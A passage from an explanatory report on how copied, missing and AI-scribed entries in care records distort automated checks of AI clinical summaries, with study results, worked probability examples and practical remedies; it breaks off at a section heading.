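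The ten-word method misses paraphrases, so it probably underestimates repetition. It may overestimate copying between colleagues, because two people who use the same template produce the same words. It also doesn't establish who wrote a passage first, because Steinkamp and colleagues assumed that each copy came from the most recent note with the same text. The figure doesn't necessarily apply to social care, because social workers' notes in this health system were shorter than clinicians' notes and contained a smaller share of duplicated text.

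The method also does not measure accuracy. It compares text with earlier text, so a correct allergy and a wrong diagnosis look the same if staff copied each forty times. Steinkamp and colleagues regard copying as a rational response to software that requires a new document for every visit and every author. They warn against a simple ban, which would leave readers searching for the same information across hundreds of short notes, but also warn that copies of an error can multiply until nobody can correct them all.

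### Errors that spread

Zhang and colleagues describe a case in which copying contributed to serious harm. An admission note said a patient would receive heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Staff copied the statement on four consecutive days, but nobody ordered the right treatment. The patient was back in hospital two days later with a clot in the lungs. In another case, physicians in several departments repeated the same incorrect reference to a gastroenterologist for seven years.

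As with a care plan, an AI might report the heparin plan as treatment given, and a lenient judge would find the drug mentioned in note after note. The medication chart, where nurses record each dose, would be a much better source for whether the drug was given.

A reviewer for Grattan and colleagues compared the copied text in 173 trainee notes with orders, medication charts, scan reports and other sources. The reviewer found 521 errors, and 149 notes (86%) had at least one. According to the copied text in one note, an oxygen reading had "improved today" and staff were stopping a heart drug. Since the author first wrote that text, the reading had fallen and staff had restarted the drug. The word "today" is particularly risky in copied text because it appears to refer to the date of the new note.

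The 86% figure may be less serious than it sounds. Most of the errors (61%) were omissions, such as an antibiotic that appeared on the medication chart but not in the plan. Physicians who type their notes also leave things out, and the reviewer did not check typed text for comparison. Outdated statements, which made up 11% of the errors, were the only kind that became more common as the share of copied text rose. Grattan and colleagues did not assess whether any of the errors affected patients.

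Some studies link heavy copying with readmissions and hospital-acquired infections. But sicker patients stay longer, and Steinkamp and colleagues found more duplication in longer records, so illness could explain much of that link. The traced cases show that copying can contribute to harm, but not how often it does.

In 18 of the 173 intensive care notes, the physical examination consisted entirely of another author's text. A reader counting sources would think that two physicians had examined the patient and found the same thing.

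### Three notes and one correction

Suppose an AI summary contains the claim "he had a stroke in 2019". A physician wrote this in an admission note, and two colleagues copied it. A neurologist later wrote that the 2019 episode was a migraine. When the check searches the record, the three matching sentences will probably rank near the top because they resemble the claim. They could push the neurologist's note out of the results that the judge receives. If that note is included, the judge receives three notes that support the claim and one that contradicts it. VeriFact drops exact duplicates but would keep a copy with one changed word.

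We can calculate how much the copies should matter. Say there was a 20% chance, before anybody read the notes, that the man had had a stroke. The odds are then 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Assume that a note is three times as likely to mention the stroke if it happened as if it did not. Each independent note then triples the odds:

odds after n independent notes = 0.25 × 3ⁿ

probability = odds / (1 + odds)

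A correction of equal weight divides the odds by three.

| Evidence | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No notes | 0.25 | 20% |
| One note | 0.75 | 43% |
| Three independent notes | 6.75 | 87% |
| One note and two copies, counted once | 0.75 | 43% |
| One note, two copies and a correction, all counted separately | 2.25 | 69% |
| The same four notes, with the copies counted once | 0.25 | 20% |

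Three notes would be independent if, for example, one writer had spoken to the man's wife, another had seen a brain scan and a third had a letter from a stroke ward. Copying makes a claim that is probably false look fairly certain. It also makes the neurologist's correction look too weak to overturn the claim, when the correction should bring the probability back to where it started. In practice the correction should count for more than one ordinary note, because a neurologist who rejects a diagnosis has usually looked into it.

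The calculation assumes that a copy adds no information, but it does add some if the person who copied the sentence rechecked it. A physician might look at the brain scan before she signs and delete the line if the scan shows no damage, so her decision to keep it is evidence. Suppose a check confirms the stroke 75% of the time if it happened and 25% of the time if it did not. A physician who checks half of what she copies will keep the line with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.875 if it is true, and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625 if it is false. Her copy therefore multiplies the odds of a stroke by 0.875/0.625, or 1.4. Two such copies, with separate checks, raise the probability from 43% to 60%, compared with 87% if both physicians had checked everything they copied.

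Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated similar weights for reports that are each right 65% of the time. Three agreeing reports from one source count as three independent reports if their errors are uncorrelated, 1.7 if the correlation is 0.3, 1.27 if it is 0.6, and one if they are pure copies.

The researchers also told four language models to count each source once. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the rule in all 744 test cases where the reports erred independently, and their answers moved further from the correct probability because the rule discarded real evidence. The rule is right for pasted text but not for notes from a ward where staff ask the patient again every morning.

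### Whether AI judges count copies

A grounding check needs only one matching note to return "supported", so copies of that note don't change the verdict when nothing else in the record contradicts it. Copies matter when the product reports a confidence level or a count of supporting notes, and when notes conflict.

In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) showed four models news reports about invented people and asked whether claims in the reports were true. The models had no other knowledge of these people. The table gives the share of false claims each model accepted.

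| Model | One report | Three identical reports | Three identical reports, with a note that they share one source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

The two smaller models, Llama 3.2 and phi4, treated copies much like confirmations and largely ignored the note about their origin. Llama 3.2 accepted none of the claims when all three copies came from one news outlet, so it had been responding to the different outlet names. Copied care notes often carry different names too. In Pennsylvania, nearly half of the duplicated text came from another author.

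*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the case of the outnumbered neurologist. Thirteen models received two conflicting descriptions, one from a government agency and one from a social media user. The models generally preferred the agency's description. When the user's description appeared twice, all 13 switched to it, even if both copies carried the same user's name. An instruction to ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough. When the description appeared once under two users' names, the models mostly stayed with the agency, so repeating the text had far more influence than adding a second name.

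Rewording copied notes doesn't stop them from looking like agreement. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, tried to change four models' answers to controversial questions. Paraphrases of one opposing document changed the answer in 70% to 77% of cases, while separate opposing documents changed it in 63% to 68%.

Other results are more reassuring. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (Ross, van der Vegt and Koopman, 2026) found that giving a model five copies of a document hardly changed how often it answered correctly, while giving it different documents on the same fact helped a lot. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* found that adding copied passages until they made up half of a patient's record had little effect on AI summaries. But neither experiment tested several copies of an error against one correction. *LaunderBench*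 (2026), which tests whether AI research agents trace repeated claims to their origin, reports that several strong and inexpensive models resist being misled by repetition, so a buyer should test the model used in the product.

A model may also recognise a shared origin but fail to account for it. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-5.5 medical claims and reports of clinical trials. When asked directly, the model picked out the report from a separate trial every time. In separate calls that asked it to weigh the evidence, it counted a second report from the same trial as independent corroboration every time. An instruction to group reports by trial reduced this error from four in five calls to none in two later tests. Grouping copies before giving them to the judge is safer than relying on it to detect them.

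### Tracing an entry to its origin

The remedy has four steps, and software can do most of the work.

1. **Find near-identical passages in the whole record.** A simple rule compares the words in two sentences. *CARE* (2026), which describes a safety check for medical summaries, treats sentences of at least five words as duplicates if their shared words make up 80% or more of all the different words in the pair. This marked 19.9% of sentences as repeats of earlier text from the same hospital stay. Template text needs separate treatment, because two physicians can insert the same line without copying each other. In a sample of 150 matches between news articles, Metales and colleagues found 27 false ones, all caused by standard wording such as login pages.

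2. **Trace each group to its first entry.** Many hospital databases have logged which text staff copied or took from a template since at least 2012, according to *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use* (2026). These logs can credit someone in the middle of the chain, as Grattan and colleagues point out, so the software should also search older notes for the same words. If the first entry quotes a letter from another hospital, the letter is the origin.

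3. **Count that entry once.** The judge should see the passage a single time, with its first author and date and a list of the notes that repeat it. The result can then read "one origin, repeated in two later notes". Judge instructions published in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) apply the same idea to web pages. They group pages by "evidence root", meaning the interview, measurement or dataset behind them, and count a page that only summarises others under the source it summarises.

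4. **Look for later corrections and prefer them.** The software should search for entries that contradict the claim as well as those that resemble it. It should date each passage by its first entry. Otherwise a physician who pastes the old stroke diagnosis the day after the neurologist's correction will make the error the newest statement in the record.

With these steps, the judge would receive one physician's statement that the man had a stroke and one neurologist's later statement that he did not. A sensible verdict would be that the record contradicts the claim, and the user could open both notes.

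Metales and colleagues tested the counting step by inserting claims into real news articles. With only one report per group of copies, phi4 accepted 9% of the copied false claims, down from roughly 60%, while its acceptance rate for true claims fell by 2.4 percentage points. Llama 3.2 improved about as much on false claims, but its acceptance rate for true claims fell by 10 points. Care notes are shorter and more repetitive than news articles, so a hospital would need its own test.

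### Where tracing fails

Paraphrased copies are the largest gap in copy detection. The text-matching software that Metales and colleagues used linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to their originals, but none of the 600 versions that three language models had reworded. Measures of similar meaning tend to mistake independent accounts for copies, because two people who describe the same event produce similar text. A more promising test checked for names absent from the earlier report. It separated AI rewrites from independent reports very well, but recognised only 17% of the articles that journalists had derived from a shared source.

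Clinical notes make this harder. A nurse who writes "on warfarin" may have read it in the physician's note or seen the tablets in the patient's bag, and the words would be the same either way. The phrase is also too short for the five-word or ten-word rule. To identify new information in hospital notes, Zhang and colleagues tried software that treated related medical terms as equivalent, but it did no better overall than simpler matching. Their human annotators agreed only moderately about what was new.

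Late notes can also cause errors in the fourth step, because a nurse's evening note about the morning may look like a correction of a pharmacist's noon note. The software should use the time of the event when the note gives it, and otherwise show both entries. A later note that leaves out the stroke doesn't correct anything, since its author may have had no reason to mention it.

Many copied statements are also true and ought to be repeated. A penicillin allergy should appear wherever someone might prescribe, and a leg amputation in 2010 remains part of the patient's history. The support for such a statement comes from the first entry and from anyone who has rechecked it since, so counting it once does not make it doubtful. Software can look for signs of a recheck, such as a new detail, a changed number or the name of the person who confirmed it. A note that reads "penicillin allergy, confirmed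 with patient today" should count as new evidence, unless last month's note already contains the same sentence.

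## What the record leaves out

Some statements never get into the record. In an invented example, a 70-year-old woman tells her doctor in March that she has stopped taking her blood pressure tablets because they make her dizzy. In June, a new doctor asks an AI how her treatment is going, and the answer doesn't mention that she stopped. The fact could have been lost at any of three points.

| Stage | What went wrong | What would reveal it |
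|---|---|---|
| Writing | The first doctor never wrote it down | A recording of the visit, or the patient herself |
| Retrieval | He wrote it down, but the software didn't pick that note | A search of the whole record |
| Answering | The software picked the note, but the model left the point out | A comparison of the answer with the retrieved passages |

Suppose the answer makes five claims about her prescription and her last few readings, and the record supports them all. The grounding check then scores it 5/5, whichever of the three things went wrong.

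The losses multiply:

share of important facts that reach the user = share written down × share of those retrieved × share of those kept in the answer

If staff write down 70% of what matters, the software retrieves 90% of that and the model keeps 80% of what it receives, the user gets 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about half of what matters. Better software can improve the last two figures, but even perfect software would give the user only 70% of it.

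### What never reaches the note

Finding out what clinicians leave out of their notes requires a recording of the visit. Weiner, Flanagan and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation*, filmed 49 visits with 11 clinicians at five clinics of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Two researchers compared each note with a transcript of the visit. The table shows the share of notes that included the issues people had raised. Psychosocial issues in the table are matters such as not having enough money for food.

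| Who raised the issue | Medical issues | Psychosocial issues |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 49% | 92% |
| Patient | 31% | 45% |

Each figure is a share of all 49 notes. Some of these notes probably come from visits in which the clinician raised no psychosocial issue and so had nothing to leave out, which would inflate the 92%. The sample is also small, and the researchers did not test whether the differences could be due to chance. Still, such a gap is plausible. A clinician who asks about housing has already decided that it matters and is waiting for the answer. A patient may only hint at a problem, and Weiner and colleagues suggest that clinicians may miss the hint, forget it before writing the note, or think that somebody else should deal with it.

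An AI that reads these notes will learn more about what the clinician asked about than about the patient's other concerns. If a social worker asks it what the patient himself is worried about, its answer may be fully supported by the notes and still leave out his main worry.

Nearly half of the notes also contained information or observations that the researchers expected to find in the transcript but couldn't. Some of this may be true, because a transcript doesn't include what a clinician saw but didn't mention. But the researchers suspect that much of it came from templates.

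The same notes did well on a standard 1-to-5 quality scale, averaging 4.0 for accuracy, 3.7 for thoroughness and between 4.1 and 4.6 for qualities such as organisation and brevity. The raters had the transcripts, so they knew what was missing. But a note that omits the patient's main concern can still be clear, short and well organised, so it will lose points on only one or two items. A buyer who hears that a product's notes score 4 out of 5 on a validated scale should ask what share of the patients' own concerns they contain.

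Hospital notes have similar gaps. For *Lost in transcription* (2025), Treloar, Ting and colleagues filmed 135 bedside discussions during surgical ward rounds at two Australian hospitals, where interns usually write the notes. A senior clinician sorted everything the teams discussed by importance, and other clinicians reviewed the sorting. "Major" points, such as a change of diet or a plan to operate, were those that would probably affect the patient's progress or delay discharge if nobody wrote them down.

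Of 1,230 major points, 832 (67.6%) were correct in the notes, 50 (4.1%) were wrong, and 348 (28.3%) were missing. The paper's abstract gives the omission rate as 32.4%, but that figure includes the wrong points. In one error, a patient said she still felt nauseous, but the note read "Denies nausea or vomiting". In another, the team wanted to remove a urinary catheter, but the plan in the note was to leave it in.

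The notes were right about 94% of the major points they covered (832 of 882), so a "supported" verdict on one of these points would usually be true. But the notes left out more than a quarter of the major points. A hospital that checked only the accuracy of what its interns wrote would miss these omissions and conclude that its notes were good.

Individual interns correctly recorded between 35.5% and 88.9% of the major points, regardless of how long they had been in the job. Each intern wrote only a few of the notes, so the extremes may partly reflect chance. Everyone also knew about the camera, which may have made them more careful than usual. Even so, a missing entry probably means much less in one intern's notes than in another's.

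### What the search misses

Roberts, Bedrick and colleagues (2026) argue in *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor* that the biggest obstacle for clinical AI will be information the search fails to find.

If an AI invents a diagnosis, the user can click on the cited note and see that the diagnosis isn't there, but an omitted diagnosis has no citation to click on. To find it, the user would have to read the whole record, which is the work the AI was supposed to save.

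They also expect search to improve more slowly than language models. Much of the research money and attention goes to the models, while many search systems still rely at their core on older word-matching methods. In 2020, a basic system from the 1960s won the first round of a competition to search papers on COVID-19. Newer methods did better by the third round, once researchers had data to tune them.

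The relevant notes that a search misses are hard to count, because someone must first know how many relevant notes exist. People who build search tests can't label every document, so they label only those that several different search systems rank highly. Their count leaves out any relevant note that all of these systems miss.

Roberts and colleagues are arguing about where the field is heading, and they don't measure how often searches of patient records miss something important. They know of no large study of how such misses affect clinical AI tools. Their evidence on attitudes comes from the first eight clinicians in an interview study. All eight mentioned worrying about invented content, but none had seriously considered missed content until the interviewer brought it up.

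The point about what users can check is convincing and doesn't depend on how fast the technology improves. The forecast is less certain, because models can now read more text at once, and if a patient's whole record fits into one request, the software doesn't need to choose passages. Roberts and colleagues accept that this will help, but they expect records to grow as hospitals share more data.

A retrieval miss can also make a wrong answer look well supported. Suppose the search finds a patient's normal kidney test from January but not the abnormal one from June. The AI writes that the patient's kidneys are working normally, and the January result supports the claim. If the grounding check uses the same search software as the AI, it may well miss the June result too. A developer should give the check a different way of searching or have it look up the latest result directly.

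A hospital can estimate how much AI answers leave out by checking a small sample. A clinician reads about 30 complete records and lists the facts that a good answer to a given question must contain, which search researchers call "nuggets". An assessor then counts how many of them the AI's answers include. A fact may be missing because the search didn't find it or because the model dropped it, and the developer can tell which by checking the passages the model received.

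### What the answer leaves out

Language models also drop facts from the passages they receive. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites a review by Kahl and colleagues of 147 AI summaries of patient charts, in which clinicians found 46 omissions and five invented statements. In another study it cites, 47% of GPT-4's summaries of emergency visits had omissions and 42% had invented content, so the balance between omission and invention differs between systems.

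Zhang, Ishfaq and colleagues (2026), in *CliniCIRCA*, describe software that turns a hospital discharge summary into a dated list of events and then into a shorter account. They tested it on 52 patients with a psychiatric diagnosis. An AI judge put all 52 accounts in the top band for faithfulness and found only five distorted claims. A separate count of medical terms showed that the accounts contained about 52% of the concepts in the original documents. Zhang and colleagues write that the judge is "blind to this coverage gap". Low coverage is hard to interpret, however, because a summary has to leave most things out.

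Much of the gap was deliberate, because the model was instructed to leave out laboratory values, examination findings, allergies and most of the patient's earlier medical history. The result shows that the model's output can omit a penicillin allergy and still get a perfect faithfulness score, but it doesn't mean that half of the important information was missing. The instructions also excluded descriptions of the patient's mood, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that changes in mood are central to following a psychiatric illness.

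An obvious remedy is to ask the judge whether anything important is missing. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 500 pairs of notes about medical consultations. One note in each pair was complete. The other had a fact removed (298 pairs) or a fact added or altered (202 pairs). The researchers gave the judge the transcript and measured how often it scored the flawed note below the complete one. Guessing would give a result of 0.5.

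Eight versions of the judge scored 0.79 to 0.94 when the flaw was an added or altered statement, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission. In practice, a judge sees one note and has no complete version to compare it with. The best of the versions that gave a score flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of complete notes, so a flag was almost no evidence of an omission. Telling the judge to look for omissions, asking it eight times and having software rewrite its instructions did not make it usable.

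Fox and colleagues think this happens because an omission gives the judge no text to check. The judge can compare a wrong dose in the note with the transcript, but it has no such starting point when asked "Is anything missing?" It helped to have a model first list the facts in the transcript and then check whether the note contained each one, so that the judge had to answer questions such as "Does the note record the clindamycin allergy?"

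| Method | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Complete notes that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best scoring judge, asked an open question | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| List and checks as separate steps | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| List and checks in one request, with time to reason | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Giving the judge a list accounted for only about a third of the improvement. The rest came from having it judge every fact separately. Averaging these verdicts hid omissions because each consultation had about 38 facts. Complete notes covered 95.3% of the facts, and notes with an omission covered 92.9%. Flagging a note whenever a critical fact was missing worked much better. The separate steps cost 45 cents per note and identify the missing fact. The single request costs about five cents but returns only a score, so somebody has to reread the note to find the problem.

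Both methods still miss most omissions. They almost never catch a fact that is missing from its proper place but appears elsewhere in the note. The method with separate steps caught none of 57 such cases, and the single request caught four. On real notes from commercial products, false alarms rose to 22.4% and 44.2%, so a buyer would have to reset the thresholds using its own notes. The method with separate steps was also worse than ordinary judges at spotting added statements, so it should run alongside a grounding check rather than replace it.

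The lead author works at Composo, which uses AI judges in its product, and nobody outside the team has labelled the omissions in the benchmark. But the central result probably isn't specific to this benchmark, because DeLucia and colleagues, whom the paper cites, also found that judges did little better than chance at assessing completeness in a different clinical task.

All of this concerned single consultations. A patient's record may contain thousands of facts, most of which don't belong in a summary, so the software also has to select the important ones. Lin and colleagues trained a model on 5,000 hospital admissions to predict which sentences from the notes a physician would cover in the discharge summary. For a new patient, the model picks the 100 most important sentences, and a judge checks whether the AI's summary covers each of them. Two clinicians reviewed the top ten suspected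 omissions for each of 25 patients. On average, at least one clinician confirmed 5.6 of the ten, compared with 3.3 when a language model chose the important sentences.

The approach is cheap, at 3 to 13 cents per summary. Because it relies on what physicians did, it may also reproduce their habits. If physicians rarely mention a patient's money worries in discharge summaries, the model will learn to treat those worries as unimportant and won't flag a summary that omits them.

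### "Not documented, not done"

None of these methods can recover a fact that nobody wrote down, so the reader has to decide what its absence from the record means. Nurses have a saying that "what is not recorded has not been done", according to *Record-keeping*, which deals with public hospitals in South Africa. The country's nursing council can discipline nurses who fail to record their care.

The saying "if it is not recorded, it has not been done" is often wrong as a rule for readers, though it is sensible advice to staff, because a nurse who recorded nothing will find it hard to prove later what she did. De Marinis, Piredda and colleagues (2010) tested it in an Italian hospital, in a paper that takes the saying as its title. Observers watched the nursing care of 21 patients who were having major abdominal surgery, and the researchers then looked for the same care in the nursing records.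 They found only 40% of the care that the observers had seen.

Nurses recorded 47% of technical tasks but only 3% of the times they taught patients something. They also recorded a smaller share of their work on days when they did more of it, so a reader who assumes that unrecorded care was not given would conclude that the busiest nurses neglected their patients most. *Patterns of communicating care and caring in the intensive care unit* cites a study by Inan and Dinç that found 77.6% agreement between the hygiene care, such as washing, that intensive care patients received and the records of that care.

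Staff know that records leave things out. In *Oncology nurses' perceptions of barriers and facilitators to CAUTI prevention*, which is about urinary infections caused by catheters, a nurse with 25 years' experience said, "If there's no record, it's like it didn't happen." The nurse added that practice had improved but staff didn't record this. An AI that compared records from before and after the change would find no improvement.

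### When silence is evidence

American courts use a narrower rule. They may accept the absence of an entry as evidence that something did not happen if the organisation regularly recorded such things. UNC School of Government's *Rules 803(7) and 803(10)* gives the example of an employee accused of stealing from a shop that issues a receipt for every sale. If there is no receipt for the missing item, the prosecution can use this to show that the employee never rang it up. *Absence Of Business Records* reports that the rule's drafters wrote of "a matter which would ordinarily be mentioned".

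Two further conditions are useful for care records. For public records, U.S. Courts' *Amendment to the Federal Rules of Evidence* requires a "diligent search". According to the text at Counsel Stack, a business record is not admissible under these rules if the other side shows that its source or preparation makes it untrustworthy. A nursing home's form fails this second condition if the home had a reason to omit falls, even though the form requires them to be recorded.

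The UNC article also shows how silence in a record can mislead. Its author remembers using both rules in practice, but found no criminal appeal in North Carolina that cited either. By the logic of the rules, that absence might suggest that lawyers never use them, but appeal judgments are a poor place to look for things that lawyers do at trial without anyone objecting.

We can put a number on how much a missing entry should count. Let r be the chance that staff record an event if it happened, and f the chance that they record it even though it did not. Then

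odds that it happened, given no entry = odds beforehand × (1 − r) / (1 − f)

The table is based on the assumptions that, before the record is checked, the event is as likely as not to have happened, and that staff never record things that didn't happen. The first three rates come from the Italian and Australian studies, and the last is invented.

| Event | Chance that staff record it | Probability that it happened, given no entry |
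|---|---|---|
| A nurse taught the patient something | 3% | 49% |
| A nurse carried out a technical task | 47% | 35% |
| A surgical team discussed a major point | 72% | 22% |
| A nurse gave a drug and had to sign for it | 99% | 1% |

When the record has no entry for a drug dose, that is very strong evidence that the dose wasn't given, because nurses must sign for each dose and almost always do. A missing entry tells us almost nothing about whether patient teaching took place.

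False entries make blanks less informative too. Suppose the care assistants in a nursing home tick the chart 98% of the times they turn a resident and 90% of the times they should but don't. A blank then cuts the odds that they turned the resident to a fifth of what they were, so a probability of 50% falls to 17%. If they never ticked falsely, it would fall to 2%. In a home where staff tick out of habit, a blank may only mean that somebody forgot to tick.

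The formula requires the rate at which staff record that kind of event, preferably on the same ward or by the same writer. Few organisations have measured this rate, but a manager can often tell whether it is closer to 3% or to 99%. Staff are likely to record an event if the form has a space for it, a colleague needs the entry and somebody follows up when it is left blank. They are unlikely to record conversation, comfort given to a patient or anything the patient mentions on the way out.

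### After a "not addressed" verdict

When the check returns "not addressed", the AI may have invented the claim, the claim may be true but unrecorded, or the check's search may have missed a relevant entry. The user should rule out a missed entry first by looking where it would normally be, such as the medication chart for a dose or the therapist's notes for a walking test.

If the entry really is missing, the next step depends on how reliably staff record such things and on what could go wrong.

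| Claim with the verdict "not addressed" | What the missing entry suggests | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| "He had his insulin at 8 a.m." | He probably didn't, if nurses sign for every dose | Ask the nurse before giving any, since a second dose could be dangerous |
| "A nurse showed him how to clean the wound" | Very little | Ask him to explain how he will do it |
| "She has no allergies" | Perhaps nobody asked | Ask her before prescribing |
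| "She lives alone" | Very little, and the AI may have guessed | Ask her, and take it out of the summary until she confirms it |

In the insulin case, the lack of an entry is fairly strong evidence, but acting on it without asking could still harm the patient. In the wound case, whether the teaching took place matters less than whether he can now clean the wound, which he can demonstrate.

Negative claims need extra care because a model can easily write them when the record is silent. If no note mentions a fall, an AI may write "no history of falls", and a lenient judge may accept this because nothing contradicts it. The correct verdict is "not addressed", unless somebody asked about falls and recorded the answer. *The Curious Silence of the Dog and Paul of Tarsus* (2012), an essay on arguments from silence, concludes that their force depends partly on the perceived authority of whoever makes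 them. A tired doctor may accept "no history of falls" from hospital software but question a colleague who says, "I didn't see anything about falls."

Asking the patient is often the quickest way to settle the matter. If she can't answer, a relative or the care assistant who was on duty may know. If nobody knows, the doctor should treat the matter as unknown and, where a mistake could cause serious harm, plan for both possibilities. For example, if the patient may have fallen last month, the doctor could examine her hip and check whether she takes a blood thinner.

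## When AI writes the notes that answers are checked against

Researchers had to film visits to find out what clinicians leave out of their notes. Many clinics and social work departments now routinely record conversations with ambient scribes, programs that also draft the notes from the recordings. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* that the health service in England uses 27 different scribes.

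An AI scribe could solve several of the problems that make care records unreliable. It records the conversation as it happens, so nobody has to reconstruct it from memory at the end of a shift or paste in yesterday's note to save time. The recording also includes the concerns that patients raise themselves, which clinicians often leave out of their notes. If the organisation keeps the recording, anyone who doubts the note can check what people said, which isn't possible with most typed notes.

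### How accurate the notes are

A scribe first transcribes the recording, and a language model then writes the note from the transcript. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) tested the second step by having a model write 450 notes from transcripts of primary care consultations, using 18 different set-ups. Doctors compared every sentence in the notes with the transcript and found that the model had invented something in 1.47% of the 12,999 sentences. In 44% of those cases, the error could have changed the patient's diagnosis or treatment. The doctors also judged that 3.45% of transcript sentences were relevant but missing from the notes.

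A rate of 1.47% meant roughly one serious invention for every five notes, since a note had about 29 sentences. The rate also depended heavily on the instructions the model received, as three of the set-ups show.

| Set-up (25 notes each) | Serious inventions | Serious omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Structured instructions | 4 | 24 |
| Revised template and style rules | 1 | 10 |
| Model extracts the facts first, then writes the note | 25 | 47 |

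Listing the facts first helps AI judges find omissions, but here, telling the AI to do so before writing made the notes much worse. A vendor can change such instructions in any update, so an accuracy figure applies only to the version tested.

In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, Menz, Scarfo and colleagues (2026) tested how much an AI scribe misses when it has only audio. Ten pharmacists used camera glasses to record simulated interviews about a patient's medicines, with the packages present. The researchers tuned the scribe on ten recordings and tested it on another 100, first with the video and then with the sound alone.

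| Item | Correct with video | Correct with sound alone |
|---|---|---|
| Patient details | 96% | 91% |
| Name of the medicine | 98% | 80% |
| Strength and form | 97% | 28% |
| Dosing directions | 99% | 91% |
| Reason for taking it | 99% | 99% |
| Other clinical notes | 98% | 99% |
| All items | 98% | 81% |

Omissions account for most of the difference. With sound alone, the scribe missed 358 items, often because the strength was printed on the box and nobody read it aloud. With video, it missed ten. Of the 1,802 items the sound-only version did record, 1,750 (97%) were correct. A buyer who checked only what the scribe wrote would therefore hardly notice that it had left out most of the strengths.

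The interviews were acted and took place in good light. Menz and colleagues tuned the instructions only on video, so the sound-only version could probably do better. The video version also made some dangerous mistakes, such as recording a prawn allergy as "no known allergies".

Studies that compare AI scribes with human writers disagree. In a study led by the US Veterans Health Administration, 11 AI scribes and several clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five simulated visits. Six raters scored the notes without knowing who wrote them, according to NEJM Clinician. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports that the scribes' notes were consistently worse. The largest gap was in a visit with background noise, where clinicians averaged 43.8 points out of 50 and scribes 20.3, according to EMJ's *Doctors Make Better Clinical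 Notes than AI Scribes*. In two visits with accented speakers, the differences were not statistically significant.

In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, raters compared 18 pairs of notes from the same outpatient appointments, one written by the AI scribe and one by a clinician. The scribe's notes scored an average of 37.06 out of 40, and the clinicians' scored 34.6. The scribe's notes were more thorough but slightly less accurate.

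The results conflict less than they seem to. In the veterans' study, the clinicians wrote from a recording, so they had the advantage that scribes are supposed to provide. The outpatient study compared the scribe's notes with notes from an ordinary clinic. Scribes may well write fuller notes than a hurried clinician, but a careful person who can replay the conversation seems to do at least as well, and much better when the room is noisy. But eighteen pairs of notes and five simulated visits are limited evidence.

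Evidence from everyday use is harder to interpret. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) analysed comments that physicians in an American hospital system sent about an AI scribe's notes. Of the safety-related comments, 18.5% concerned wrong drug names, doses or instructions. In a separate survey, physicians also reported invented examination findings and billing details. But the physicians commented on only 467 of 50,123 visits, and 415 of the 470 physicians never commented. Some may have corrected errors without reporting them, so the study can't give an error rate.

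In *Ambient AI in Primary Care*, a survey of British general practitioners, 55% of the 141 who used an AI scribe rated its notes better than standard ones, and 32% said errors occurred often or always. Doctors may still prefer a full draft with mistakes to a short note of their own, provided they find the mistakes.

### What social workers reported

In February 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute that studies how AI affects society, published a study of AI scribes in social work. The study's interviews took place from spring to autumn 2025 and covered 17 councils in England and Scotland, according to CASCAIDr (2026). Oliver Bruff, a researcher at the Institute, presented the findings in a CELCIS webinar, *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?* Most of the 39 interviews were with social workers who had used the tools, and the rest were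 with council managers and experts from industry and universities.

The social workers were mostly enthusiastic. Some had halved the time they spent on documents, while others saved two or three minutes here and there. Some could work normal hours for the first time in years. They also felt more present in meetings with families because they no longer had to take notes, and one used the time she saved to ask children how school had been.

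But even the most enthusiastic users had seen errors. One draft described symptoms of suicidal ideation that nobody had mentioned in the conversation. The social worker noticed and removed the passage before filing the record. Other drafts contained the wrong people's names, or dwelt on the weather or somebody's pets when the important point was that a child's parents were having intense arguments.

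Social workers were responsible for finding these errors but had little guidance on how to do it. Some read every line and saved no time. Others skimmed the draft for two minutes and pasted it into the council's system. Parker (2026), an associate director at the Institute, adds in *Scribe and prejudice?* that low-level gender bias in a summary may be harder to spot than a false statement.

Interviews like these can establish that certain errors happen and that reviewing habits vary, and can help explain why, for example because a council bought the tool to relieve overworked staff. They cannot measure how often errors reach the record, because people can't report errors they missed. Bruff said no interviewee thought there were AI errors in her own records, but some had seen possible ones in their colleagues' work. If that is typical, at least some people who trust their own checking are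 missing errors.

The interviews also cannot show whether scribes make records worse. Parker acknowledges that a scribe, used responsibly, may produce notes as good as or better than those a stretched social worker would write. Councils have no detailed comparisons of different tools, although 85 of them were using the same tool in 2025.

The records already matter in court. *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"* (Hilborne, 2026) reports a warning that social workers' use of AI transcription tools is affecting the integrity of written documents and poses significant risks to family justice. Use will probably grow, since the British government issued guidance in November 2026 to help more care services adopt AI (Department of Health and Social Care, *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care*, 2026).

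### How an error comes to support itself

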